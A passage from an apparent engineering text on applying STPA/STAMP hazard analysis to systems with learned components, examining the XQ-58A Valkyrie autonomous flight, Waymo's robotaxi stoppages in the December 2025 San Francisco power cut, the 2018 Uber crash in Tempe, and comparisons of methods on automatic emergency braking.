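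The last finding was that the remote pilot had no direct indication of what the agent was doing or whether it was flying the aircraft. The pilot's display showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but the agent was not always in control when it was. One reason, judging by the control structure, may be that the mode could be on while the agent was still waiting for the flight computer to accept its request for control. A yes-or-no signal for "autonomy in control" did exist, apparently on the autonomy operator's side, but the pilot would have had to be told about it by voice. A pilot who wrongly thinks the agent is flying may leave the aircraft with nobody in control. Bowers and Thomas recommended an unambiguous indication on the pilot's own display.

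The aircraft's design was fixed by the time of the analysis. The team could compensate for some of the gaps by adding or changing test procedures, but Bowers and Thomas call this heavy-handed and recommend using STPA during design instead. They describe the three layers as "effective but imperfect" because the aircraft's mechanisms would not have prevented every likely problem. The Air Force Research Laboratory's public account, *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*, is more positive, reporting that the three-hour flight on 25 July "proved out" the multi-layer safety framework.

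### A favourable case for the weak form

The Valkyrie is the best available evidence for the weak form of the argument, which concerns only hazard analysis. A neural network that nobody could interpret controlled a real jet, yet the method still produced specific findings that engineers could act on, and none of them depended on how the network had learned to fly.

The pilot's missing indication is a good example, because the same problem occurred on an aircraft with no reported learned component. In *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator Test*, McCafferty and Bumgardner analysed a remotely piloted model of an Airbus A320 with electric propellers. They found 73 unsafe control actions across 33 commands. In one, the operator does not move the control stick although the automatic guidance is no longer flying the aircraft. The indicator showed that the guidance system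 was healthy and could take control, but not whether it had. McCafferty and Bumgardner proposed an audible tone whenever control changed hands. They knew of the Valkyrie analysis, so the two results are not fully independent, but the weak form predicts this similarity.

The formation-flight study allows a closer comparison because in 2015 other analysts had applied STPA to the same manoeuvre with a conventional controller. Hobbs and colleagues identified six hazards, none of them related to machine learning. They drew three from the 2015 analysis and related ones: flying too close to another aircraft or the ground, losing control, and leaving the permitted airspace. They took a fourth, an excessively violent manoeuvre, from work on an automatic system for preventing crashes into the ground. The two new hazards were failing to keep the test data and failing to carry out the planned operations.

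The network's training mattered for safety further down in that analysis. Hobbs and colleagues wrote a set of "soft" constraints, such as staying out of the leading aircraft's jet wash, which is tolerable for a moment but dangerous for longer. They planned to train the network to respect these constraints, but the guard would not enforce them. They therefore required briefing the safety pilot on this gap, and left the pilot to decide when to intervene.

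Several circumstances made the Valkyrie an easy case. TWZ, a military news site, reported that the flight stayed within offshore ranges in the Gulf of Mexico, where a crash would threaten few people. The remote pilot could disable the agent, and the aircraft could then safely fly straight and level until the pilot took over. Most importantly, the automatic trip depended on speed and altitude, which ordinary instruments measure, and not on the contents of an image. If the trip on the clinic door had to recognise a person before it could stop the motor, it would need its own perception network, which would also make errors.

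DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, announced in July 2026 that an AI agent was flying a modified F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base. The U.S. Air Force keeps pilots in the cockpit on these flights to monitor the agents, and an officer quoted in The Aviationist's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026) said the pilot can always start and stop specific algorithms. *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the Air Force intends to have 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032. Routine service will be harder than testing. Hobbs and colleagues limited their planned test to daylight, clear weather and airspace with no adversary, none of which a combat aircraft can count on.

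This example does not support the strong form of the argument, which extends to verification and certification. The team assumed the worst about the network because they could not verify it. McCafferty and Bumgardner noticed a similar limit with their electric aircraft. They could use STPA to identify the hazard of too little power, but not to determine whether they had picked the right batteries. That required verification and validation, which many of their colleagues had at first expected STPA to provide.

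### How far the results depend on the analysts

Bowers and Thomas judge that STPA was effective at finding new hazards and gaps, but no second team analysed the flight with another method. An experienced test squadron might have found some of the same problems without STPA. They recommend spending at least five days on a detailed analysis and including operators, system experts and, if possible, STPA specialists, so they expect the result to depend on who takes part.

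SAE International, a standards body for vehicle and aerospace engineering, has tried to make that less dependent on chance. Its *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), known as J3307, is a 42-page document that customers can cite in contracts and companies can use to show regulators that they carried out a proper analysis. According to Vernacchia's *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025), J3307 gives the objectives, the activities and the results that the team must document for each part of STPA's four steps. It also covers management support, experienced facilitators and a written project plan. J3307 sets out what the work must include, and an earlier SAE document, J3187, describes how to do it.

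Mark Vernacchia chaired the group that wrote SAE J3307. In *Learnings from Creation of SAE J3307* (2025), he reports that 95 per cent of its members already practised STPA and the rest were familiar with it. The group modelled J3307 on SAE's standard for FMEA, the method that Leveson regards as unsuited to modern systems. When one member of the approving committee argued that J3307 should be only a recommended practice, this choice let Vernacchia cite the FMEA standard as a precedent.

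A year later, *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) described an audit based on J3307. A government-funded team had spent several years applying STPA to an information system whose failure would have serious consequences. The team was talented, but the project was not producing what was expected by its sponsors, who had to decide whether to continue, change course or pause. The auditors read the team's documents, interviewed people in and around the project, and scored 70 items from 0 (not addressed) to 3 (fully addressed).

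| Score | Items |
|---|---|
| 0, not addressed | 57 |
| 1, partially addressed | 10 |
| 2, mostly addressed | 1 |
| 3, fully addressed | 0 |
| Not applicable | 2 |

The project earned 12 out of 204 points, or about 6 per cent. Thomas and Young concluded that the team had used the vocabulary of STPA without performing most of the required activities. They blamed the lack of an experienced facilitator, formal training and a project plan. They also acknowledged that J3307 did not exist until March 2025, so the score partly measures the team against rules that had not been published when it did the work. They pointed to the Valkyrie as an example of how to do STPA properly.

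The diagnosis is plausible, but both auditors have a stake in it. Thomas helped develop STPA and worked on the Valkyrie analysis, and William Young created a version of STPA for security. They say the standard helped by explaining a lack of progress that people might otherwise have put down to "STPA doesn't work". If a project's success is evidence for the method but its failure is evidence only against the people who used it, no project can be evidence against the method. The worksheet also measured whether the team followed the process, not whether it found the hazards that mattered, so a team could score 3 on every item and still miss an important hazard.

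Some researchers have run tests that STPA could fail. In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) measured whether people using STPA and two rival systems methods reached the same results on different occasions, and how well those results matched a reference analysis. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods showed only weak to moderate reliability and validity, with no statistically significant differences between them. A defender of STPA can fairly ask how well trained the participants were, but the answer shouldn't depend on the test results.

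STPA did better in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, by McCormack, Read and Hulme. Four analysts each applied a different method to a hypothetical task, and the researchers compared the results with a benchmark. The analyst using STPA found the largest share of the benchmark's risks and raised the second-fewest false alarms. But because only one analyst used each method, STPA's result may be due to that analyst's skill.

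Other methods have the same difficulty. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, in *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, describe reliability and validity problems in hazard analyses from the car, aviation and process industries. Sadeghi, in *Validation in Risk and Hazard Analysis in Safety-Critical Industries*, finds that researchers have paid little explicit attention to whether such analyses are valid, and develops a framework for checking those made with STPA.

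J3307 makes a fairer test possible because it defines good execution before anyone knows the result. Researchers could give several trained teams the design documents of a system that later had an accident, without mentioning the accident. An outsider would first check each team's work against the standard. If teams that met it still missed the cause of the accident, or named largely different hazards from one another, poor execution could not explain the failure. STPA passed a similar test in the fertilizer plant comparison, where the STPA team did not know about the fire.

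## Robotaxis stopped by a San Francisco power cut, 2025

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, relies on a small remote staff to help hundreds of driverless cars, whereas the Valkyrie's remote pilot watched over a single aircraft. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led many of Waymo's cars to request help at the same time. Stopped cars blocked intersections, an ambulance, and firefighters on their way to two fires, although nearly all of the cars seem to have worked as designed.

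### The evening of 20 December

A substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers in the city. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped abruptly at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking. Others stopped in the middle of intersections, and drivers had to swerve around them.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that they can go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. Requests came faster than the staff could answer them, so cars waited. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that cellular networks also failed, but Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog of requests and doesn't mention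 the networks.

Waymo (2026) and the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2026) later filed accounts with the state commission that licenses passenger services. The times below come from those filings, except for the time of the mayor's text message, which comes from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
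| 12:00 pm | The first signals go dark, and the cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters arrive at the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests rise far above the usual level and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a stopped Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
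| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire truck |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of stopped cars than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff or first responders had to move the car in the rest, which numbered at least 63 according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. The authority also mistakes the number of stops for the number of cars when it writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Some of the stops had ordinary causes such as a congested merge, so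 the total doesn't show how many resulted from unanswered requests.

The city's transportation agency counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. First responders moved at least four cars, while Waymo knew of two. The city's figures are probably too low, because its staff were busy with the emergency and did not record everything.

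### Who could command the cars

The car is at the bottom of the control structure. Its software commands the steering and brakes, using a process model that includes the state of the traffic signal and the positions of other road users. Learned components supply much of this model. Remote assistance is one level up, where an assistant answers the car's requests but the car does the driving. Fleet operations has authority over both and can pause the service, recall cars or change their software.

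The traffic signals are an input that Waymo can't control, and they depend on the power grid. Emergency dispatchers can intervene by calling Waymo's hotline or sending the company a message to avoid an area. Firefighters next to a car can try hand signals, speak to Waymo's staff through the car's outside microphone, or move the car themselves if Waymo releases it to them.

At least three unsafe control actions occurred that evening. In the first, remote assistants were busy with other cars and gave their confirmation late, which left a car waiting in traffic at a dark signal. Such a delay can block the road even if every part of the control loop works as specified.

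Fleet operations also suspended the service late, when many cars were already among dark signals. Waymo knew about the outage by about 3 pm, when its own buildings lost power, but did not suspend the service until nearly an hour after the requests surged. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so fleet operations probably lacked that feedback during the outage.

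The third unsafe control action is that fleet operations does not move a stopped car while an ambulance or fire engine needs the road. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm. The calls totaled two hours and 36 minutes, most of it spent on hold, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said the surge in requests had also delayed its answers on the hotline. A single cause disabled two protections that looked separate, as with the two O-rings in Challenger's booster joint.

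### A hazard that depends on the number of cars

A car at an intersection has no fallback as harmless as the Valkyrie's level flight. A single car can sensibly wait for an answer if the answer comes quickly, but waiting becomes dangerous when many cars do it at once.

A small calculation shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose N cars are driving among dark signals. Each drives for T minutes on average before it sends a request, then waits W minutes for the answer, so together they send N/(T + W) requests a minute. If there are n assistants and each request takes s minutes of an assistant's time, the staff can answer at most n/s requests a minute. Once every assistant is busy, the two rates are equal, which gives

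W = Ns/n − T.

In an invented example, 40 assistants each take one minute to answer a request, and each car drives for twelve minutes between requests. With up to about 520 cars, every car gets its answer in a minute. With 600 cars the wait is three minutes, and with 800 it is eight. The formula ignores random variation and the effect of traffic jams, but it shows why a protocol can work well for years and then fail within an hour.

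This fits Waymo's explanation. At the California Public Utilities Commission's *Prehearing Conference* (2026), its lawyer said the company had designed the protocol early in its deployment to favour asking for confirmation, and that the protocol had worked in smaller outages. Success in outages below the threshold doesn't show how the protocol will perform above it. Tesla's representative said at the same conference that its cars had kept running. Each car had a human driver, so there was no shared staff to overload.

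Outsiders can't do this calculation for the actual evening of the power cut. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, but the company declined to tell city supervisors the ratio of remote operators to cars.

### Whether perception failed

No public evidence shows that a learned component mistook a dark signal for something else. Waymo told the commission that its cars can confidently recognise inactive signals "in most contexts" and did so in the vast majority of situations that day. That wording allows for some failures. Waymo holds the detailed logs and has an interest in how others interpret them.

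The requests could have had two causes. The learned perception network might have been unable to tell whether a signal was dark or hidden from the cameras, or the car might have recognised the dark signal but been unable to determine whether it was safe to cross. Waymo doesn't distinguish between the two in its accounts. If the first was common, the network contributed to the disruption through uncertain outputs rather than wrong ones.

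In both cases the car stopped, requested help and waited, as its designers intended. The disruption occurred because many cars did this at once and too few people were available to respond. Unlike the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, where perception errors played a part, this incident is good evidence for the premise that software can cause harm without anything breaking. A fleet with hand-written perception software and the same protocol could have blocked the same streets.

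Testing the perception network alone would not have revealed this problem. Engineers would show the network pictures of dark signals and count the correct answers. A network that recognised 99 in 100 and referred the doubtful one to a person would look excellent. The engineers could use this result to help estimate T, the driving time between requests, but not the number of cars on the road, the number of assistants or the time each answer takes. A simulation of one complete car would also miss the problem if the simulated assistant always answered promptly.

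### A STAMP study after the event

The outage prompted Juan Pimentel and Gregory Guska, of the consultancy Omnex, to analyse what happens to a fleet at city intersections when infrastructure fails. They presented the study, *Using STAMP for the Modeling and Control Of Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, at MIT's STAMP workshop on 26 March 2026, three months after the outage. They misdate the outage to 22 December.

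The analysis separates the company's own cars, which it can control, from traffic lights, other vehicles and pedestrians, which it can only monitor. It then models two control structures. The first has a single car and one remote operator, who takes direction from the fleet operator. The second has N cars and M remote operators on a shared wireless network, and is the only one that can represent a queue.

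The losses in the hazard analysis are congestion, blocked emergency responders, crashes and injured pedestrians. The unsafe control actions include timid driving by the car's software and wrong advice from a remote operator, such as reporting that a red light is green. The scenarios that lead to these actions include a power cut, a wireless failure, slow communication and overloaded operators.

Pimentel and Guska recommend that the fleet anticipate failures, withstand surges in communication and have fallback rules for when an expected answer does not arrive. They also envisage protocols for cars to negotiate with one another at intersections. The fallback rules are most relevant to 20 December, because Waymo's cars waited until someone answered. However, the study does not specify what a car should do when nobody replies. Crossing, staying put and pulling over can each be dangerous, depending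 on the traffic.

The study has weaknesses as an analysis of this event. It presents congestion and availability as extensions of STAMP, although the handbook's definition of a loss already covers both. It lists "timid driving" without specifying when it is unsafe, although the handbook requires that context and timid driving is often safe. The remote operator errors it lists are all wrong answers, but the problem in San Francisco was late answers. It treats overload only as a scenario and lists no unsafe control action by the fleet operator, such as suspending the service too late.

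### Whether an earlier analysis would have found it

An analysis done before December 2025 would plausibly have found the hazard, because much of the necessary information was available. In an earlier filing, the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency stated that driverless cars had impeded first responders more than 50 times by August 2023. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls to Waymo's hotline, totalling 38 minutes, but Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. Waymo also knew that its cars sent requests for help at dark traffic signals, because it had designed them to do so.

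From there, the steps of STPA lead fairly directly to the problem. "Remote assistance gives the confirmation too late" is a standard entry for a mistimed command. An analyst who asks why it might be late will soon think of too many requests arriving at once, and a power cut is an obvious way for that to happen with requests about traffic signals. However, the analyst has to draw many cars sharing one remote assistance staff, because the problem doesn't appear in a diagram with one car and one assistant.

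Identifying the scenario would not have been enough to establish how many cars Waymo's staff could handle. The company would also have needed the queue calculation, a simulation or a drill in which hundreds of cars requested help at once. Someone who plans call-centre staffing might also have spotted the problem without STPA. The case therefore supports analysing the whole system more than it supports any one method of doing so. It is also easy to overestimate in hindsight how obvious the scenario was.

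### Changes, and a new burden on perception

Besides the alert, Waymo introduced a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there handle dark signals more decisively and send fewer requests. It also told the March hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and created a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first.

In the formula, marking a region lengthens T, and the alert lets fleet operations reduce N sooner. But the confirmation protected against a car entering an intersection when it shouldn't, for example because one signal in the area still had power and was red. With fewer confirmations, more depends on the car's own perception, so Waymo needs stronger evidence that the perception is right.

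The public authorities have moved more slowly. The city's transportation agency asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet and to have companies test them in exercises with local agencies. Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo for more information on rider safety during operational disruptions, then approved an expansion of the service on 14 August (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). San Diego's transit agency had objected that stopped cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the December outage. The staff ruled the objection out of scope, partly because the Department of Motor Vehicles is responsible for safe operation on the road. A proposed decision in the commission's wider proceeding, *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), covers topics such as permits, exemptions and airports, but not emergency plans.

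According to the California Legislature's summary, the state law AB 1777 requires that emergency officials be able to reach a remote operator within 30 seconds, and that a company direct its fleet away from an area within two minutes of an official message. STPA produces constraints of this kind. Whether a company can meet the 30-second limit during a citywide emergency depends on how many people are calling and how many staff are free to answer.

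Dark signals are only one possible trigger. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) reports gridlock involving Waymo cars during the Fourth of July celebrations, after which the mayor called for statewide standards for major events and emergencies. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended its Bay Area service in November because of heavy rain and local flooding.

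## The fatal Uber test-vehicle crash in Tempe, 2018

The evidence that a learned component made a mistake is much stronger for a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, than for the San Francisco power cut. At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide street. The sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed those seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

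### How the software predicted movement

Uber had fitted the car with eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software drove only on routes that Uber had mapped, at up to 72 km/h, by day or night. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The software classified every object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". A learned component almost certainly did this, although the NTSB does not describe how Uber built it. The class helped determine where the software expected the object to go. The software assigned vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along it, and combined this goal with each object's tracking history, meaning its earlier positions. It assigned no goal to objects classified as "other" and treated them as stationary.

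Two features of this design were important in the crash. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software stopped using an object's tracking history whenever it reclassified the object. It could therefore treat a person walking steadily across the road as a new, motionless object several times in a few seconds. The software also did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's observed speed and direction, but only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

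### The last six seconds

Herzberg was crossing from the median, on the car's left, towards the right-hand lane, where the car was travelling. The road was dry and lit by streetlights, and there was no crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continues at 71 km/h |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
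| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round it on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency and withholds hard braking |
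| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to pass Herzberg on the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds it could no longer steer round her, and it began a one-second delay that Uber's designers had specified and called "action suppression". The delay applied whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the deceleration by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. During the delay, the software checked whether the danger was real and gave the operator time to take over, but it did not alert the operator that the delay had begun.

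After the delay, the software braked hard only if it could still prevent the collision within those limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. It was not programmed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

### The other protections

Volvo had equipped the car with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could detect pedestrians, but they switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said that their radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misinterpret each other's signals, and that the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. After the crash, engineers changed the frequency of Uber's radars and settled which system had priority. Volvo's system stayed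 on when Uber resumed testing nine months later.

The operator had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. On the night of the crash she was streaming a television show on her phone, and she was looking down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. People are poor at watching a machine that seldom fails, a problem known as automation complacency.

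Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. After a new tablet made it easier to record unusual events, Uber gave both jobs to one operator, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, even though Uber's checks between April 2017 and February 2018 had caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. The division that developed the car had more than 1,000 employees but no formal safety plan and nobody whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

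### What the Board concluded

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure "to monitor the driving environment and the operation of the automated driving system", because her personal cell phone visually distracted her throughout the trip. It listed five contributing factors and attributed the first three to an inadequate safety culture at Uber's Advanced Technologies Group:

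- the group's inadequate safety risk assessment procedures
- its ineffective oversight of vehicle operators
- its lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency
- the impaired pedestrian's crossing of N. Mill Avenue outside a crosswalk
- the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing

The classifier is not in this list. The Board addresses it in a separate finding that Uber did not adequately manage the risk from its software's known limitations, including the software's inability to classify Herzberg correctly and predict her path. In other findings, the Board criticises the braking design and the decision to disable Volvo's system without fully replacing it.

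### Two readings of the same record

In the system-level reading, the rest of the system should have tolerated a wrong classification, because mistakes are ordinary in software under development. Uber had removed some of the protections against them, such as Volvo's automatic braking and the second person in the car. It had never specified others, such as keeping an object's earlier positions when its class changed.

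The clearest omission was a software requirement to handle people who cross away from a crosswalk, a danger Uber knew about. The company trained its operators to look out for these pedestrians, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians on the road. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Mars Polar Lander was lost after a similar omission.

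The component reading starts with the classifier, whose changing classifications of Herzberg began the sequence. If it had classified her correctly and consistently, the car would probably have braked in time and needed none of the other protections. Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, took this view in his blog post *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality*, calling the failure of the perception system the "high level problem". Molloy and McDermid (2022) explain in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* that when a system uses an object's class to predict its movement, a misclassification can lead to a wrong prediction of the object's future position. They name this as one of the factors in the Tempe crash.

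### Changing one factor at a time

One way to compare the interpretations of the crash is to change only one factor and ask whether Herzberg would have lived.

| Single change | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| The software classifies her as a pedestrian early and consistently | Death avoided |
| The software keeps to one wrong class, such as bicycle | Unclear |
| The software keeps her earlier positions when the class changes | Earlier braking, but nobody tested this change alone |
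| The software expects pedestrians to cross away from crosswalks | Unclear, perhaps none |
| The software does not wait one second before braking | Very little |
| The software may brake hard just to soften an impact | Very little |
| Volvo's emergency braking stays on | Death avoided |
| The operator watches the road | Death avoided |

The car needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's braking limits, so the software had to predict the crossing a little more than two seconds before impact. If it had consistently classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, it could have based that prediction on her movement. The NTSB says only that the software "might" have done so, which makes this outcome probable but not certain.

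Consistent classification alone might not have led the software to predict the pedestrian's path correctly. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, it had kept the same wrong class long enough to use some tracking history, and both times it predicted that she would travel along the left lane. A longer history might have outweighed the goal it had assigned to her, but the record does not show this. The component reading is therefore strong if it assumes a stable and correct classification, but much weaker if it assumes only a stable one.

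Uber reran the sensor data through a version of its software from September 2018. This version classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than four seconds before it. The new software also retained tracking histories, allowed for pedestrians away from crosswalks and contained other improvements, so the rerun does not show which change mattered.

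Allowing for jaywalking pedestrians might not have helped by itself, since a goal assigned to pedestrians is useless if the software never classifies the person as one. The Board's account is ambiguous on this point. In one passage, the Board attributes the software's failure to classify Herzberg as a pedestrian to the lack of a crosswalk. In a later one, it says the software could identify pedestrians but did not allow for jaywalking. If the first passage is right, the failure to allow for jaywalking also contributed to the misclassification.

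Changing only one of the two braking rules would have made little difference. When the software detected the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and moving at 19.3 metres per second. Stopping from speed v within distance d takes a constant deceleration of v²/2d, here roughly 8.5 metres per second squared. Police tests showed that the car could manage about 9 on that road, but Uber's limit was 7. Without the delay, the software would have classed the collision as unavoidable a second sooner and responded with the same alert and gentle slowing. If the delay had remained but the software had been allowed to brake harder to soften an impact, it would have had 0.2 seconds to do so. Even with both rules changed, the limit on how fast braking could increase would still have applied, and the car would have hit her at perhaps 50 to 55 km/h.

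The evidence for Volvo's system is better. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle, and emergency braking alone avoided the collision in 17, because the slowing car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the impact speed was below 16 km/h. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling at about the maximum speed at which Volvo designed the system to protect pedestrians. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, later repeated the scenario on a track with a standard car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

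The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. A driver coming out of the preceding curve might not have seen her when the radar detected her, but would have had a clear view from 74 metres away. The estimate is cautious, since a car braking as hard as the police tests allowed can stop from that speed in about 21 metres.

The effect of a second person in the car is harder to estimate. That person's job had been to watch a laptop and record events, so they might also have been looking down. Their presence might have discouraged the operator from watching television, but no simulation can test that.

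### Systems analyses of the crash

Stanton (2019), in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, applied eight methods to the crash, including Causal Analysis using Systems Theory (CAST), which applies STAMP to past accidents. The study came out eight months before the NTSB's final report and drew on a preliminary report and press coverage, so the Board's later evidence corrects some of its claims, including that the road was unlit and that Uber disabled Volvo's braking to prevent an erratic ride.

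Stanton's main worked example uses AcciMap, a method that arranges causes by level, from equipment up to governments and international bodies. It gives more weight to the pressures that brought the tests to Arizona than the Board's probable cause does. California had revoked the registrations of Uber's cars in a dispute over permits, Arizona's governor had encouraged the company to test there instead, and several companies were competing to release the first fully autonomous car. The analysis also cites the lack of international standards for testing such cars. Its recommendations include two drivers with dual controls who regularly swap tasks.

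Three human factors experts compared the methods and judged that only CAST and AcciMap covered every level of the system. But they rated CAST as complex, slow and hard to use, and Stanton recommended AcciMap. Neither method's account of companies and regulators explains why the classifier's output kept changing.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Applications of CAST to AI Incidents* (2025) identifies 14 hazards across 100 AI incidents. One common cause of losses was a failure to maintain minimum separation, which is also what happened in Tempe.

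*From Nobel Prize(s) to Safety Risk Management* (Appicharla, 2025) uses a different systems method and reaches a conclusion that favours the component reading. It argues that the NTSB should have treated the neural network's failure as a contributing cause. It notes that the Board did not investigate the classification algorithms, say whether the training data had gaps, or ask Uber for that information. Too few training images of people pushing bicycles at night, for example, would need a different remedy from a fault in combining radar and lidar data. The public record doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

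### Whether the two explanations compete

Perception error and unsafe interaction are complementary explanations of the Tempe crash, because neither was enough to cause it alone. A correct classification would probably have saved Herzberg, and so would Volvo's braking or an attentive operator, so her death required all three to be missing. STAMP can also treat the classifier's mistake as a flaw in the software's process model.

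The rule that discarded tracking history is part of both explanations. The lidar had detected an object in the road for the last 5.2 seconds before impact, and the changing labels would have mattered much less if the software had kept a continuous record of the object's positions. The rule did harm only because the classifier kept changing the object's label.

Poor perception had also weakened the system's design. Uber added the one-second delay because it feared that its software would detect dangers that did not exist and brake violently for them. With more reliable perception, the designers would have had less reason to withhold braking. Volvo's system did not have this delay, but it too had to recognise a pedestrian before it could brake. Restoring Volvo's system would therefore have left the car dependent on perception, though on two partly separate systems rather than one.

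The two readings still lead to different priorities. An engineer who accepts only the system reading might restore the missing protections without finding out how often the classifier fails, which determines how often those protections have to work. An engineer who accepts only the component reading might improve the classifier but leave a distracted operator as the only protection against its next mistake.

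System-level analysis could have identified the hazard of failing to brake for someone crossing away from a crosswalk, so the crash supports the weak form of the argument about learned components. As with the Tesla crash in Florida, it does not support the strong form, because identifying the hazard would not have shown whether the classifier could recognise a woman pushing a bicycle at night.

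## Automatic emergency braking analysed with STPA and an extension for machine learning

Automatic emergency braking slows a car when a collision is close and the driver has not reacted in time. Volvo's version, which was switched off in Uber's test car, would probably have saved Elaine Herzberg. Several research groups have analysed the function, so it offers a rare chance to compare hazard analysis methods on one problem. Radar and cameras detect objects ahead, a collision controller estimates the risk of hitting them, and a brake controller sets the pressure on the brakes. Programmers can write all of the software by hand, but a learned component may recognise the objects instead, and in some experimental designs a trained network decides when to brake.

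The controller can cause harm by not braking when the car is about to hit something. It can also cause harm by braking hard when nothing is in the way, so that the car behind runs into the braking car. Reducing one of these errors usually increases the other.

### Four methods on one brake

Sun, Li and Zio (2021), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, applied the four methods to an emergency braking system to learn which suit automated vehicles. One of the four, the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), describes a system as a set of functions and looks for ways their normal variation can add up to an accident. They judged all four methods using a theory from information systems research that predicts whether people will adopt a new tool. Their criteria included how completely a method identifies hazards and causes, which phase of a product's life it suits, and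 how much time and skill it takes.

No method was best overall. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* (2024), a study of autonomous ships, summarises the result as advantages and disadvantages for all four, and Sun, Li and Zio discuss combining them. However, a theory of adoption is an odd basis for comparing the methods. It can show that engineers will find a method useful and easy, but they may do so even if the method misses the most dangerous hazard.

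In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) applied both methods to the same collision avoidance system. One of them used STPA, and another used FMEA without seeing the STPA results. The STPA analysis identified 22 hazards and the FMEA analysis 21. Of these, 13 were found with both methods, 9 were found only with STPA, and 8 were found only with FMEA.

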